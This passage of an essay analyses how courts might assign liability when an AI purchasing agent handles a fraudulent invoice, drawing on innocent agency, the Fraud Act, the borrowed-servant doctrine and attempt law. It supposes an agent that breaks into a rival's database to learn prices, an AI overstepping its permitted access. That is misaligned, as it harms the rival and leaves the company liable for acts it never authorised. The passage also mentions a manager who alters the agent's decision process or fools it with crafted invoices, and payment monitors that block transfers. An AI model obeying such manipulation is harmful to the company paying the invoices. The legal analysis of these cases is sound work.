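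Breaking these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The Act doesn't give victims a right to compensation, but it could help them win it. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. A victim might then use a reviewer's useless "block" button as evidence against the firm that designed it.

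### Crimes through an unwitting helper

These statutes are new, and a court would decide much of the invoice case under older law that judges developed for dealings between people. One such doctrine, innocent agency, concerns criminals who get someone else to carry out the crime. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum, told her it was medicine and asked her to give it to the mother's baby. The nurse put the bottle aside, but her five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, as if she had given the laudanum herself.

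The dishonest manager is in a similar position when his monitor replaces an honest payment or when he has altered the agent's decision process. He intends to steal, and the agent carries out some or all of the act. The same is true if he searches for an invoice that will fool the agent. He can't defend himself by saying that a better agent would have resisted.

The doctrine of innocent agency assumes that the wrongdoer acted through another person, such as a small child or a deceived adult. That person's innocence matters because a person's free and informed choice to do wrong usually prevents the law from treating someone else as the cause. The law doesn't regard software as capable of such a choice, so a prosecutor can treat the AI agent as a tool, like a burglar's crowbar, and reach the same result without calling it innocent.

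Neither approach helps when no human has a guilty mind. Suppose an honest manager tells the agent to find cheaper packaging, and it breaks into a rival's database to see what the rival pays. A person who did this deliberately would commit a crime, but the agent can't be guilty and the manager didn't intend the break-in. Prosecutors could charge the manager or the software firm only with an offence that doesn't require intention, if one fits.

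English law once had a similar problem with victims, because it seemed that only a human mind could be deceived. The Fraud Act 2006 fixed this for false statements by covering those submitted to a machine. The forger can therefore be guilty of fraud even if only the purchasing agent reads the invoice.

### A worker on loan

Employers are generally liable for harm their employees carelessly cause at work. If one employer lends a worker to another, the borrowed-servant doctrine helps decide which of them is liable. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (House of Lords, 1946), a harbour authority had hired out a crane and its driver to a firm that loaded ships, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The firm could tell the driver which cargo to move but not how to work the crane, so the authority remained liable, even though the hire contract described him as the firm's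 servant.

The purchasing agent is rather like the crane driver. The company tells it which suppliers to pay, but the software firm's training largely determines how it reads an invoice. By that comparison, the software firm would be liable for a careless reading. Liability would be less clear if the company had written detailed instructions for checking accounts and ran its own monitor, because it would then control part of the method too. English courts have accepted since 2005 that two employers can both be liable for the same worker's carelessness.

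The comparison fails because the doctrine transfers liability for an employee's wrong. A crane driver can breach a duty of care to other people, but the law places no such duty on an AI agent, so there is no wrong to transfer. The software firm also exercised most of its control before the work began, and it may be "lending" the same agent to thousands of companies at once. A court would have to decide whether the firm or the company was itself careless, or whether the agent was a defective product. Knowing who could decide *how* the agent did its work would still help the court answer those questions.

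### A theft that failed

When a monitor blocks a payment, nobody loses money, so there is usually nothing to compensate. Criminal law can still punish a failed attempt. In England, a person is guilty of an attempt if they intend to commit the crime and do something "more than merely preparatory" towards it. Many American states require a "substantial step" instead. Lawmakers, like philosophers, disagree about whether luck in the outcome should affect punishment. English law generally allows the same maximum sentence for an attempt as for the completed crime, while California usually halves the sentence.

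A clerk who knowingly sent $4,800 to a fraudster would be guilty of an attempt even if the monitor was certain to stop the payment. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who thought he was handling illegal drugs, although the powder was harmless.

The law of attempt fits the agent badly because it depends so heavily on intent. If the agent was only careless, even a human in its place would not be guilty of attempted theft. If it somehow meant to enrich the fraudster, the law still has no way to charge it, and an honest manager whose monitor blocked the payment has done nothing wrong. A blocked proposal can therefore have no legal consequences.

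The record of a blocked payment may matter later, though. If the software firm knew that monitors had been blocking such payments for months, it could hardly claim that the first one to get through was unforeseeable. Tesla's record of McGee's strikeouts helped the plaintiffs for much the same reason.

The law of attempt is more useful against the dishonest manager with the idle override. He scored 0 on Beckers's formula because his override never sent any money. But he had installed it, switched it on and left nothing more for himself to do, which is probably more than mere preparation. He planned to divert the money only if the agent didn't send it, but that condition is unlikely to protect him, because courts often treat a conditional intention to commit a crime as an intention.

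English prosecutors might not need to charge an attempt. Under the Fraud Act, someone whose job is to protect another's money commits fraud by dishonestly abusing that position to cause a loss or make a gain, and failing to act can count as abuse. If the manager saw the agent's payment to the fraudster and deliberately let it through, prosecutors would have to prove his dishonesty and intent, but not that his override caused the loss. The diverting rule in his monitor would be good evidence of both dishonesty and intent.
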